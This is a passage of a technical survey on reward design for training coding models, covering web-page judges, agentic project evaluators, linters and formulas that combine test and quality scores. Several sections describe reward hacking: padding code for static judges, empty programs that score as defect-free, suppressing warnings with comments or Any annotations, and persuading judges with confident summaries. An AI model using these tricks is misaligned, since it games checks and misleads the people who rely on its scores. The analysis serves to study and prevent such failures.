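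On benchmarks, success rates were 15 to 21 percentage points lower when o3 noted insufficient testing, debugging or analysis, or an incomplete implementation. In real conversations, the associations between these habits and whether code was merged or survived were weaker, and fewer were statistically significant. Noisier outcomes explain some of the difference, but a rubric built from benchmark failures may also overstate how much developers care about each habit. The critic's developers warn that models like it could reinforce some patterns of behaviour and penalise others.

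Newer methods may increase the risk because they look for criteria that separate the current attempts. *DRACO* (2026) prompts a model to write criteria that a given trajectory fails, since a criterion that every attempt meets gives no training signal. If the attempt mostly succeeded, the model is told to look harder for small faults, such as "an unnecessary detour". *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) similarly asks for the single criterion that best distinguishes possible continuations. The criterion that best separates a group of good attempts may be trivial, and when all of them pass, dividing by the standard deviation can turn that difference into a full-sized update.

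Scoring every pass above every failure does not help in such groups. A developer could leave the advantages small when the scores are close, or penalise only conduct that is rarely useful, such as repeating a failed command unchanged. Qwen's approach does not prescribe a workflow, because it relies on users' complaints about whatever bothers them. But those users were senior engineers at one company, so a model trained on their complaints will also learn their preferences.

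## Judging interfaces and large projects that tests cannot specify

Most of the rubrics so far supplement existing tests. When a model builds a web page from a few sentences or a whole program from a general specification, tests cover so little of what the user wants that a judge has to supply most of the reward. *The Verification Horizon* describes the Qwen team's judges for both kinds of task.

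### Grading a web page from its code and screenshots

The team's first judge for web pages is static. It reads the source code and looks at screenshots but does not use the page. It works through a checklist that averages 25.9 items per task, grouped into six categories.

| Category | Share of items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 37.7% | Does the search box filter the list? |
| Content | 19.0% | Are all the requested sections there? |
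| Visual quality | 13.3% | Do the colours match the request? |
| Layout | 12.9% | Do any elements overlap? |
| Ease of use | 9.3% | Can a visitor tell what is clickable? |
| Technical | 7.2% | Does the page load without errors? |

The judge gives each item a score from 0 to 10. Its ranking of eight models over 671 tasks was close to the human one. The reported correlations imply that it ordered 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models as people did, depending on which Qwen model was the judge. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between two pages. The paper does not explain how it counted ties, which may account for much of the disagreement. Errors on single pages average out in a ranking over hundreds of tasks, but not in reinforcement learning, which compares a few attempts at one task.

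A static judge is also instructed to verify dynamic behaviour from the code, although it cannot observe what happens when someone clicks. If a page contains a well-written function for submitting a form but attaches it to a button that does not exist, the code can look complete even though the form does nothing.

### One evaluation in a browser

The team's interactive judge operates the page. Suppose a user asks for a bakery's order page on which the price changes with the size of the cake and the form rejects orders without a phone number. An evaluation would go roughly as follows:

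1. A program opens the page and extracts a structured list of its buttons, fields and headings, along with any keys it responds to. The system also writes two lists of criteria. A critical one might be that the price changes with the size, and a detail might be that the page highlights the chosen size.
2. A planner model writes the whole list of actions at once: click "Large", click "Order" with the phone field empty, type a number, and click "Order" again.
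3. Playwright, a tool that controls a browser, carries out the actions. It records the screen, changes in the page's structure and any error messages.
4. A judge model looks at frames from the recording, together with the source code, and scores the criteria. If the price did not change after the click on "Large", the judge can see that the feature failed, however convincing the code looks.

Planning every action in advance saves time. *CogEvol* (2026), a project on generating interactive learning pages, found that a general-purpose web agent takes five minutes to tens of minutes per page, which is too slow to provide a reward at every training step. But the planner cannot react to what happens on the page. If clicking "Large" opens an unexpected pop-up, the later clicks may miss the form, and the judge may fail a page that works.

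The planner can also miss features. When the Qwen team gave it the checklist as an extra input, the average ratings of pages by Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen model both rose by about 15 Elo points, probably because the unguided planner had left some working features untested.

### Longer code and plainer pages

The team trained models by reinforcement learning with the interactive judge and with two static ones. Under the static judges, the models wrote more and more styling code and JavaScript because longer code raised their scores. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and scores on test tasks were higher. The paper shows these results in training curves and gives no final figures.

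The team's explanation is that the interactive judge rewards what the page does rather than what its code contains. That is probably part of the reason, but this judge also receives the source code, so it could still favour length. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It trained one reward model on code alone and another on recordings of pages in use, without the code, and used each to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen model trained with the recording-based reward wrote 35.7% less code than the other, and 11.5% of its websites failed to build, compared with 18.7%. The two Qwen models were of comparable quality overall.

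The Qwen team also used its interactive judge to choose fine-tuning examples. An intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus wrote four pages per request, and the team then fine-tuned the model on the pages the judge selected. The model's score on an internal benchmark with human raters rose from 78 to 84. Its Elo rating on the automated benchmark QwenWebBench rose from 1509 to 1545, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons with the earlier version. The human result is stronger evidence because the team's reliability tests use the same judge to score QwenWebBench. The paper doesn't test fine-tuning on randomly chosen pages, so some of the gain may come from the extra fine-tuning rather than the judge's choices.

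Interactive judges have a different weakness. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model mainly on requests for small browser games. When an interactive judge provided the only reward, the games worked better but looked worse. The model had learned to simplify the visuals and leave out features while keeping a few interactions that the judge could easily confirm.

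To prevent this, the team compared a screenshot of each game with one of GPT-5.5's version and subtracted a penalty if the policy's game looked clearly worse:

reward = (interaction score − visual penalty) / 100

| Reward | Functionality | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.1 | 81.5 |
| Interactive judge | 60.5 | 71.3 |
| … with the visual penalty | 58.2 | 82.3 |
| … and extra credit for code that worked | 63.2 | 87.5 |

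The penalty restored the appearance but removed about half of the gain in functionality. For the last version, the team recorded which JavaScript functions ran during each successful action. Training then reinforced the code of those functions more strongly in good attempts and discouraged it less in bad ones. A static judge could not provide this information because it never runs the page. The scores come from a benchmark whose judge differs from the one used in training, so the policy probably did more than learn one judge's preferences.

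### Agreement with people

Chi and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Arena, which runs public comparisons of AI models, also used 6,858 pairs of websites to measure how well interactive judging predicts human preferences. For each pair, a user had requested a site, spent at least a minute trying the two versions, and voted for one. Random guessing would match the vote half the time.

| What Gemini 3 Flash received | Agreement with users |
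|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and a screenshot | 67.6% |
| Code, a screenshot and a recording of the site in use | 69.1% |

More than half of the improvement came from a single screenshot. Neither addition helped when GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge. The agent that made these recordings chose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. In an exploratory comparison of reward models that saw no code, agreement was 70.1% with recordings from this kind of agent, 69.0% when the actions were planned in advance, as Qwen plans them, and 68.0% when the clicks were random. Planning in advance therefore seems to lose little accuracy.

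An agreement of 69% is better than it sounds, because users' votes partly reflect taste. For *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had two experts reassess 100 pairs from an older collection of Arena votes. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 77.4% of the time.

Interactive judging did less well in that study. An agent that operated each page and graded it with a rubric agreed with expert labels 60.6% of the time. The best static judge reached 70.3% and people 84.6%, but both compared two pages side by side, which is easier than giving each page its own score. GPT-4.1 reached 65.0% when it graded pages one at a time from a rubric without operating them, and 66.2% when it was also given the agent's findings.

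Li and colleagues also tested 502 specific checks, such as whether a button performs a certain task. The agent and GPT-4.1 were each right 75.1% of the time, but they made different mistakes:

| Judge | Accepted features that worked | Working features accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent using the page | 82.4% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 reading the code | 72.1% | 90.0% |

The code reader more often accepted features that looked right but did not work, while the agent more often rejected working features because it had failed to operate them. Repeatable false acceptances are probably more damaging in training, as Egashira and colleagues' experiments suggest. But an agent that consistently fails to drag objects, for example, would teach the policy to avoid designs that need dragging.

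Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. In 2026, Chi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a list of requirements for browser games, many of them based on users' complaints. The model identified 71.1% of the unmet requirements when it played the games, compared with 63.0% when it didn't, and it still recognised about 92% of those that were met.

Agreement figures also depend on what the human raters can see. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of changes to web applications, checked its browser judge against a human rater on 300 test runs. The judge agreed with the rater 95.0% of the time when screenshots were enough for the rater to decide, but only 38.5% of the time on the 39 runs that the rater had to inspect live. A judge can interpret a recording correctly and still be wrong about the application if the recording doesn't show the problem.

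### An agent that inspects a whole project

For large projects, the specification describes what the software should do and how other programs call it, but leaves the internal design open. Full coverage could take hundreds of tests, and each design has its own unusual cases. The Qwen team therefore uses an agent to evaluate the code. The agent turns the specification into a checklist, reads the generated code, and writes and runs its own tests over several rounds. It then reports the share of checklist items that passed and an overall score, with 8 or more counting as acceptable.

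The team checked this evaluator on 104 tasks from NL2Repo, a benchmark whose tasks come from real projects with existing tests. For each task, it collected up to four versions by different models and compared the evaluator's scores with the test results. Early instructions led to several kinds of failure, and the team revised the instructions to prevent them:

- The evaluator often read the code without running it, or wrote only trivial tests.
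- It tested functions separately, so a project that could not even be imported might score well.
- It sometimes repaired bugs before grading, ran the project's own tests, or excused failures as reasonable design choices.
- It read far more code than it needed, which left less room for the relevant parts.

Across the first four versions of the instructions, the share of tasks on which the evaluator chose the candidate with the best test score rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version with more detailed rules lowered it to 59.6%. The team concludes that too many rules overwhelm the model, but the differences are noisy, since what appears to be the same model with the fourth version scored 62.6% in another table. The average test score lost through wrong choices did not improve (0.086 with the first version and 0.089 with the fourth), because the evaluator made fewer wrong choices with the fourth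 version but lost more on average with each one.

The next table compares four models as evaluators. The third column is calculated from the reported rank correlations and counts a tie as half correct. The last column is the average test score of projects the evaluator rated 8 or higher.

| Evaluator | Chose the best version | Pairs ranked correctly | Test score of accepted projects |
|---|---|---|---|
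| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 79% | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 78% | 0.595 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 75% | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 71% | 0.611 |

The models differ clearly in how well they rank projects but hardly at all in the quality of the projects they accept. A developer who only wants to filter training data could therefore use a cheaper evaluator, but reinforcement learning needs reliable rankings. All four are lenient, since the projects they accepted had average test scores of only about 0.6.

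### Selecting training data under a fixed budget

To find out whether the scores improve training, the team had a strong in-house model write complete projects from specifications. Simple rules removed failed runs and left 19,050 trajectories. The same in-house model then acted as the evaluator, and the team fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 Turbo on projects that scored at least 8. The model scored 11.41 on long-project tasks before training. Each later score is an average of three evaluation runs:

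| Training data | Trajectories | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61* | – |
| Chosen by the evaluator | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52* | – |
| Everything | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

*These runs ended at step 426.

Training on examples the evaluator selected scored 1.91 points higher than training on the same number selected at random. Even the random selection added about 10 points over the starting model, so most of the improvement came from training on such projects at all. The benefit of filtering is uncertain, because when the model was trained on all the data, its score fell by 2 points between two checkpoints and then rose by 3.6.

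Training on all 19,050 projects gave the best final result but took about 40% more steps. The filter saves little if generating projects uses most of the resources, because the team had to generate all of them before discarding half. It is more useful when training time is the limit.

### When the judge writes its own checks

If an evaluator's checklist omits a requirement, a project loses no points for failing to meet it. For example, the specification for a calendar program might require support for time zones, but the checklist might not include it. A program that gets every time zone wrong can then pass every item. The risk is greater when the same model writes both the project and the checklist, as in Qwen's training experiment, because both may contain the same misinterpretation of the specification.

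On *JoyFrontBench* (2026), an automated judge agreed with people on 83% of 726 ready-made criteria for web applications. Studies that supply the criteria do not measure whether a judge can find faults without them. Chi and colleagues tested this by withholding the list of requirements and asking agents to find what was broken in games. Agents had difficulty whether they played the games or only read the code.

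Comparing the evaluator with existing tests does not solve the problem either, because a judge that finds a real fault that the tests miss would appear to be wrong. *The Verification Horizon* does not report how many of a specification's requirements the checklists covered.

The team also says its judges still struggle to assess some qualities of interfaces, such as whether an animation feels smooth and whether the page responds quickly enough. A few frames from a recording may show that a menu opened without showing that it stuttered.

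Omissions in functional checks are easier to measure. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) creates faulty versions of 165 applications, each violating a particular requirement. A good set of tests accepts the original and rejects every faulty version, and coding agents struggled to write such sets from the specifications. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) similarly checks whether agents' validation programs reject wrong implementations without rejecting correct ones. Running Qwen's evaluator on such faulty versions would show which requirements it tends to miss.

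## Static analysers and linters as part of the reward

A judge that writes its own checklist may omit the requirement that a program violates. Static analysers avoid this problem because they run the same checks, written in advance by people, on every program. However, these checks are not specific to the task. They can show that a program builds a database query unsafely, but not whether the query returns the right rows.

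### What the tools look for

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study*, sorted the 1,551 rules of five popular Python linters into five categories:

| Category | Share of rules | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 47% | Comparing types with `==` instead of `isinstance()` |
| Style | 25% | Naming a variable `l`, `O` or `I` |
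| Misused objects | 19% | Using a variable before defining it |
| Wrong syntax | 6% | A `return` outside any function |
| Contradictory logic | 4% | A condition that can never be true |

Nearly three-quarters of the rules therefore concern style and good practice. Other tools are more specialised. Mypy, one of the five, infers the type of each value and reports mismatches, such as dividing text by a number. Bandit looks for risky calls, such as `eval`, which runs any text as code. Radon measures cyclomatic complexity, which rises with the number of branches in a function. The most thorough tools, such as CodeQL, follow values through the program to check whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation.

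### From warnings to a score

The simplest score is 1 if a program has no warnings and 0 otherwise. This treats a missing type annotation as seriously as a security hole. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, instead give each warning a weight from 0.5 (information only) through 1 (low), 2.5 (medium) and 5 (high) to 10 (critical). With W as the sum of the weights,

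quality = 1 / (1 + W)

One low-severity warning reduces the score from 1 to 0.5, and one critical warning reduces it to 0.09. Later warnings subtract much less. An eleventh low-severity warning, for example, subtracts less than 0.01. A policy whose code triggers many warnings therefore gains little from fixing them one at a time.

In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) give a program a score of minus infinity if it fails any test, and otherwise minus the total weight of its security warnings and Pylint messages. Security warnings have weights of 10 to 30 and every Pylint message has a weight of 3, so ten style complaints lower the score as much as one severe security flaw, and a likely crash lowers it no more than a badly named variable. They call these weights preliminary. They used the score to accept or reject GPT-4o's revisions of its own code,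 not to train a model.

### REAL

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) describes REAL, a training method that combines static analysis with unit tests.

For security, Yao and colleagues built a detector that covers 18 kinds of weakness. For example, a program might ask a user for a maximum price and search a hotel database. If it pastes the user's text into the database query, the user can type a command instead of a price and the database will run it. This attack is called SQL injection. The detector marks where untrusted input enters the program and where it could do harm, then searches for an unprotected path between them. If the program sends the price as data, separately from the query, the detector finds no such path. In unclear cases, the detector tends to report a defect, because Yao and colleagues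 put catching vulnerabilities ahead of avoiding false alarms.

For maintainability, they used Mypy, which reports missing annotations and mismatched types. The reward is

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of unit tests passed

where quality is 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 otherwise. The paper's overview describes the two parts as averaged, which implies an α of 0.5. A program that cannot run gets −1.

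Yao and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They evaluated them on three benchmarks: SecCodePLT+ (164 test tasks prone to various security weaknesses), SafeSQL (85 database tasks) and APPS+ (519 algorithmic problems, checked with Mypy). The table shows the 7B model's results. Each cell gives the percentage of programs that passed all the tests, the percentage with no detected defect, and the percentage that met both conditions.

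| Training | SecCodePLT+ | SafeSQL | APPS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 / 39.0 / 11.0 | 64.7 / 88.2 / 58.8 | 59.0 / 15.8 / 10.8 |
| Fine-tuning on good solutions | 86.6 / 51.2 / 46.3 | 81.2 / 89.4 / 72.9 | 52.6 / 86.9 / 46.6 |
| Tests only | 78.0 / 34.8 / 28.7 | 87.1 / 5.9 / 3.5 | 66.7 / 15.0 / 12.1 |
| Analyser only | 34.1 / 83.5 / 28.7 | 63.5 / 100 / 63.5 | 56.5 / 94.4 / 54.1 |
| Both (REAL) | 75.6 / 82.9 / **61.6** | 85.9 / 100 / **85.9** | 66.7 / 92.3 / **62.0** |

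Training on tests alone made the database programs much less safe. For the largest model, the share of programs without a detected defect fell from 88.2% to 5.9%, and the two smaller models also ended below 10%. Yao and colleagues do not explain the fall, but a test-only reward doesn't penalise pasting input into a query if the result is right. Adding the analyser prevented the fall and lowered functionality by at most 2.4 points. REAL also had the best combined result at every size, except at 0.5B on SecCodePLT+, where fine-tuning reached 45.7% and REAL 39.6%.

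The same detector supplied the reward and measured the outcome, so a score of 100% means only that this detector found nothing. The paper gives no error rates for the detector. The same problem affects another comparison, in which the detector replaced ready-made security tests as the source of the quality reward. The 7B model's combined score on SecCodePLT+ was 61.6% with the detector and 31.7% with the security tests. On APPS+, some of the rise from 16% to 92% may come from adding type annotations, which programmers often leave out of short solutions.

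### Why an empty program gets full marks

In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone, and the model learned to submit empty code or only comments. An empty program has no defects for an analyser to find. In the following example, the last column adds the quality half of REAL's reward only if every test passes:

| Program | Tests passed | Quality | Quality alone | REAL's sum | Quality only after all tests pass |
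|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nearly works, one warning | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Works, one warning | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Works, no warnings | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The empty program ties with the best one when the reward is quality alone. When the reward is the sum, it ties with a working program that has one warning and beats the program that nearly works. If a task is too hard for the policy, an empty program may get the highest reward in its group, and training would reinforce it. REAL's penalty of −1 may catch a blank file if the tests crash when they call a missing function, but a function that does nothing can run without an error. Requiring the tests to pass first removes this incentive.

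Rewarding quality alone does not always have this result. In the main experiments, the 7B model trained this way solved 56.5% of APPS+ problems, down from 59.0% before training. The 0.5B model's solve rate fell from 19.7% to 4.4%, even though 99.8% of its programs had no detected defects.

Learned security graders have the same weakness, because empty code would always count as safe. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to recognise vulnerabilities and used it as a reward. To avoid rewarding empty code, they also compared each program's length and structure with the original model's answer. Their formula gives an empty program −3 and an insecure program of normal length 2.

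### Two smaller studies

Robeyns and Aitchison combined Pylint, Mypy, Bandit, Radon and checks of their own in one library, and trained with GRPO on this reward:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality

The format term is 1 if the answer contains one well-formed block of code. Solutions to standard benchmark problems were too simple to differ much in quality, so they generated 200 Python problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They trained three small models with and without the quality term:

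| Model | Quality score, without → with | Share of tests passed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

The paper concludes that quality improved without any loss of correctness, but OLMo's results contradict this. Unlike REAL, the study also included a blind human comparison, in which expert annotators preferred the Qwen model trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 pairs of programs. That model also passed more tests, so the preference may partly reflect correctness.

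The weights allow the empty-program exploit. An empty block of code would get 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70, while a program that passes every test but has one medium-severity warning would get 0.64. The models evidently did not learn this exploit, perhaps because they rarely or never produced an empty block.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used Bandit for the security part of their reward:

reward = 0.6 × function + 0.4 × security

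The function score is 0.2 if the program parses, 0.4 if it also runs and 0.6 if it prints anything. Passing tests adds at most another 0.4. A program that prints nonsense but has no Bandit warnings therefore gets a total reward of 0.76, more than the 0.60 given to a correct program with the worst security score.

The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and evaluated each version on 20 problems. The best version wrote valid Python for 60% of them, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, but it passed at least one test on only one problem. Bandit found no security issues in any version's programs, so the results provide no evidence that the security term made the code safer.

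Sijwali and Saha call their evaluation a pilot. Robeyns and Aitchison's study is more informative, but it is also best regarded as a pilot because it used 200 problems and models of at most 3 billion parameters. Of the three, only REAL has several benchmarks and detailed comparisons, but its solutions are short, averaging 128 to 203 tokens. None of the three studies trained an agent to change an existing project.

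### False alarms and missed defects

The best recent evidence on the reliability of such warnings comes from Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. They ran Bandit and a similar tool, Semgrep, on working programs written by three models and compared the warnings with independent security verdicts. The verdicts came from security tests for SecEvalPlus, real attacks on a running server for BaxBench, and a language-model judge for RiskyPy. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, and its last two columns are calculated from the reported figures. J is again 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Here it equals the average difference in a pass/fail quality reward between secure and insecure programs.

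| Benchmark | Insecure programs with a warning | Secure programs with a warning | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 4% | 2% | 0.02 |
| BaxBench | 32% | 36% | −0.03 |
| RiskyPy | 94% | 86% | 0.08 |

On SecEvalPlus, the tools missed almost everything. On RiskyPy, whose creators selected tasks that trigger warnings, the tools flagged secure and insecure programs almost equally often. A reward for having no warnings would have provided almost no information about security on any of the three benchmarks. These figures pool different tasks, so the difference in warning rates between secure and insecure attempts at the same task could be larger or smaller. The verdicts on RiskyPy are uncertain, since two human experts agreed on only 66% of a sample.

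General rules cannot catch some of the missed defects. A tool can recognise a weak encryption function, but it usually cannot determine that only administrators should be able to delete an account, because that depends on what the application is for.

Warnings can also contradict the task. BaxBench requires each server to accept connections from outside its container, and Semgrep has a rule against that setting. Lunghi and colleagues passed warnings to the models as they wrote code and told them to put the task first. The models still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the servers unreachable. A reward based on the same rule would encourage a policy to remove the setting too, although functional tests would catch this particular mistake.

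An example from Blyth and colleagues shows how a model can clear a warning by breaking the program. Bandit flagged a query that inserted a table's name as text, and GPT-4o replaced the name with a `?` placeholder. The database is SQLite, which accepts placeholders for values but not for table names, so the new query always fails. The paper still describes the problem as resolved.

Measuring success with the same tools hides such failures. In all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy (four ways of passing warnings to each of the three models), the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly. According to the independent judge, security improved significantly in only two. These experiments used warnings to guide models as they wrote code, not to train them, but REAL's evaluation is circular in the same way.

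### Metrics for maintainability

Maintainability is harder to check than security because no attack or test can establish whether code is maintainable. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that cyclomatic complexity indicates how complicated a program's structure is but is not a validated measure of how easily people can maintain it. Code can score well on such measures and still be hard to extend. Claude Opus 4.8's helper function for warnings, which sent only the first line of each message through the intended route, could easily pass every general lint rule.

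Some metrics match expert opinion. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) compared several with human assessments, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The average human expert scored 0.88. CodeScene's Code Health scored 0.96 and Microsoft's Maintainability Index 0.90, but the rating from SonarQube, a widely used analyser, scored only 0.75, with an AUC of 0.60. Counting lines also worked fairly well, because the experts found large files hard to maintain. A policy trained to reduce line counts might just split large files into small ones, so agreement with experts on existing code does not guarantee a good reward.

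Developers also turn off some of the tools' default rules. Yang and colleagues examined the settings of 3,094 projects and found that these rules were mostly about style. About a third of the projects using the linter Ruff had disabled its limit on line length. A reward that uses the default rules would penalise code that these maintainers accept, so training on real projects should use each project's own settings.

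### Silencing a warning

Analysers usually let programmers suppress warnings, since some are wrong. According to *CodeCureAgent* (2025), adding the comment `//NOSONAR` to a line of Java hides every SonarQube warning about that line. All five Python linters that Yang and colleagues studied also accept instructions in comments. A policy could therefore raise its score by adding a short comment and leaving the defect in place. Tests would not detect this, because comments do not change what a program does. With Mypy, a policy could also label values as `Any`, which counts as an annotation but turns off most type checks on them.

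Human developers also suppress warnings. *Quieting the Static* (2023) examined suppressed warnings in Java projects and found that many suppressions left problems for later and many responded to misleading warnings. A training system can delete suppression comments before the analysis or penalise new ones. Pylint has a rule that reports these comments, but projects using Pylint disable it more often than any other rule. The paper on REAL does not state whether its training system removed such comments.

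### What the tools do better than a judge

Apart from these special instructions, an analyser ignores comments. A policy may sway a judge by writing that an input has already been checked, but the comment does not remove the path from the input to the database. An analyser whose version and rules are fixed also normally gives the same result for identical code, unlike the rubric judge in Gerek and colleagues' study.

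Analysers can also be very fast. Robeyns and Aitchison's library takes less than a second per attempt. With all its rules enabled, Ruff took at most about a second on each of 1,000 projects, although Pylint sometimes took more than 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues found that security tools that analyse code more deeply, such as CodeQL, were too slow for training that samples thousands of programs per step. Many of these tools also need code that compiles.

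One experiment used a linter as the only reward. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, divided Pylint's overall rating by 10 and used it to train diffusion models, which write code by refining a whole draft instead of adding one token at a time. Their results for DiffuCoder were:

| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Pylint rating | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
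| Any extractable code | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |

Using the linter avoided test runs and shortened each attempt by 9.4%. But on HumanEval, rewarding any answer from which a program could extract code did almost as well, so little of the HumanEval gain can come from Pylint's more detailed checks. For a second model, Dream-Coder, the Pylint reward made little difference compared with tests.

Analysers are therefore most useful in the reward when they check for specific, serious defects that they can identify reliably, such as unsafe database queries or syntax errors. When an agent edits an existing project, the reward should count only the warnings that its patch adds or removes. Otherwise the score would depend mostly on code the agent did not write, and the agent could raise it by cleaning up unrelated files.

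## Formulas for combining test results with quality scores

Developers need a formula to combine an attempt's test result with its quality score from an analyser, rubric or judge. Given the same scores, training can reinforce an attempt under one formula and discourage it under another.

### One group under four formulas

Most published designs follow one of four patterns:

- Addition: the reward is the test reward plus the quality score.
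- Tests first: the reward is the same sum, but failing attempts get nothing for quality.
- Separate comparison: a second advantage compares the passing attempts with one another, and training adds it to the advantage from the tests.
- Redistribution: the passing attempts keep their total advantage from the tests, but the better ones get a larger share.

The table shows the advantages that each would give to eight invented attempts.

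| Attempt | Tests | Quality | Tests alone | Addition | Tests first | Separate comparison | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | pass | 1.0 | +0.50 | +0.95 | +1.13 | +1.96 | +0.67 |
| C | pass | 0.6 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.73 | +0.42 | +0.40 |
| D | pass | 0.4 | +0.50 | +0.35 | +0.53 | −0.35 | +0.27 |
| E | fail | 0.9 | −0.50 | −0.15 | −0.88 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| F, G | fail | 0.2 | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.88 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
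| H | fail | 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.95 | −0.88 | −1.00 | −0.50 |

The columns have different scales, so only values in the same column are comparable. All four formulas favour A and B over C and D. Only addition gives E any benefit from its high quality score, and only the separate comparison discourages D, which passed the tests.

### Adding the scores

Developers often weight the two parts of the sum:

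reward = (1 − w) × test reward + w × quality

If quality lies between 0 and 1 and w is below 0.5, no failing attempt can outscore a passing one. With w at 0.7, E scores 0.63 despite failing, while D passes and scores 0.58. With w at exactly 0.5, a failing attempt can tie with a passing one, as the empty program did under REAL's reward. Masud and colleagues recommend putting all scores on a common scale before adding them and reporting how the results change with the weights. They found that papers rarely mention such rescaling.

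Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested weighted sums on maths problems. They combined a program that checks the final answer with a learned reward model, and compared the sums with a design that keeps right and wrong answers in separate bands. In that design, wrong answers get between −0.05 and 0.05 and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05, depending on the reward model's score. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model:

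| Reward | Problems that are easy to check | Problems that are hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Sum, 10% checker | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, 50% checker | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, 90% checker | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Separate bands | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| … with more weight on problems where scores vary widely | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best weighted sum was hardly better than the checker alone, while putting the same two signals in separate bands was clearly better. Scale may partly explain why the sums helped so little, since the reward model's raw scores have no fixed range and the paper doesn't mention rescaling them. If the sums used the raw scores, the reward model could have dominated even with a weight of 10%.

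### When every attempt fails

Suppose the group contains only attempts E to H. Tests alone give all four an advantage of zero. If the judge's scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 count as rewards, the average is 0.35 and the advantages are +0.55, −0.15, −0.15 and −0.25. Training then reinforces E solely because of the judge's score, although E failed the tests. In the group of eight, E's advantage was −0.15 because the passing attempts raised the average.

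Whether this partial credit helps depends on why the judge preferred E. If E found the faulty function but missed one edge case, reinforcing the attempt makes a later success more likely. But the whole attempt gets +0.55, so training also reinforces the incorrect edit. If the judge gave E 0.9 for a confident summary, the policy learns to write confident summaries, and no passing attempt in the group counteracts this.

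Tao and colleagues found that graded scores were more useful among wrong answers than among right ones. Grading only the wrong answers raised the average from 59.4 to 61.4 on easily checked problems and from 62.2 to 68.4 on hard-to-check ones. The checker rejects some correct answers to hard-to-check problems because of their form, and partial credit reduces the harm from these mistakes. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the training problems in this experiment were ones where the checker worked well.

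The self-judging method of Wu and colleagues is one way to limit the risk in coding. The policy compares pairs of its own failed attempts, looking for progress such as searching the right files or making a plausible edit. It sees the human fix when judging but not when working on the task, so it doesn't have to rely only on the agent's own account. The method turns the comparisons into scores, ignores scores within half a standard deviation of the average, and rescales the rest so that the extra reward stays between −0.15 and +0.15. If E to H had the scores above, E would get +0.15, H −0.15, and F and G nothing.

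Wu and colleagues got their best results when they gave all passing attempts the same reward and refined only the rewards of failing ones. The gain was less certain for their larger, 32-billion-parameter model, whose score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 34.4% to 35.5%, a difference within the variation between evaluation runs. The agents' measured behavior also changed little. For example, the share of attempts that opened a relevant file before the first edit rose from 73.3% to 74.8%.

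Even with a small cap, the update can be large if training then divides by the group's standard deviation. In this example, the division turns +0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15 into +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

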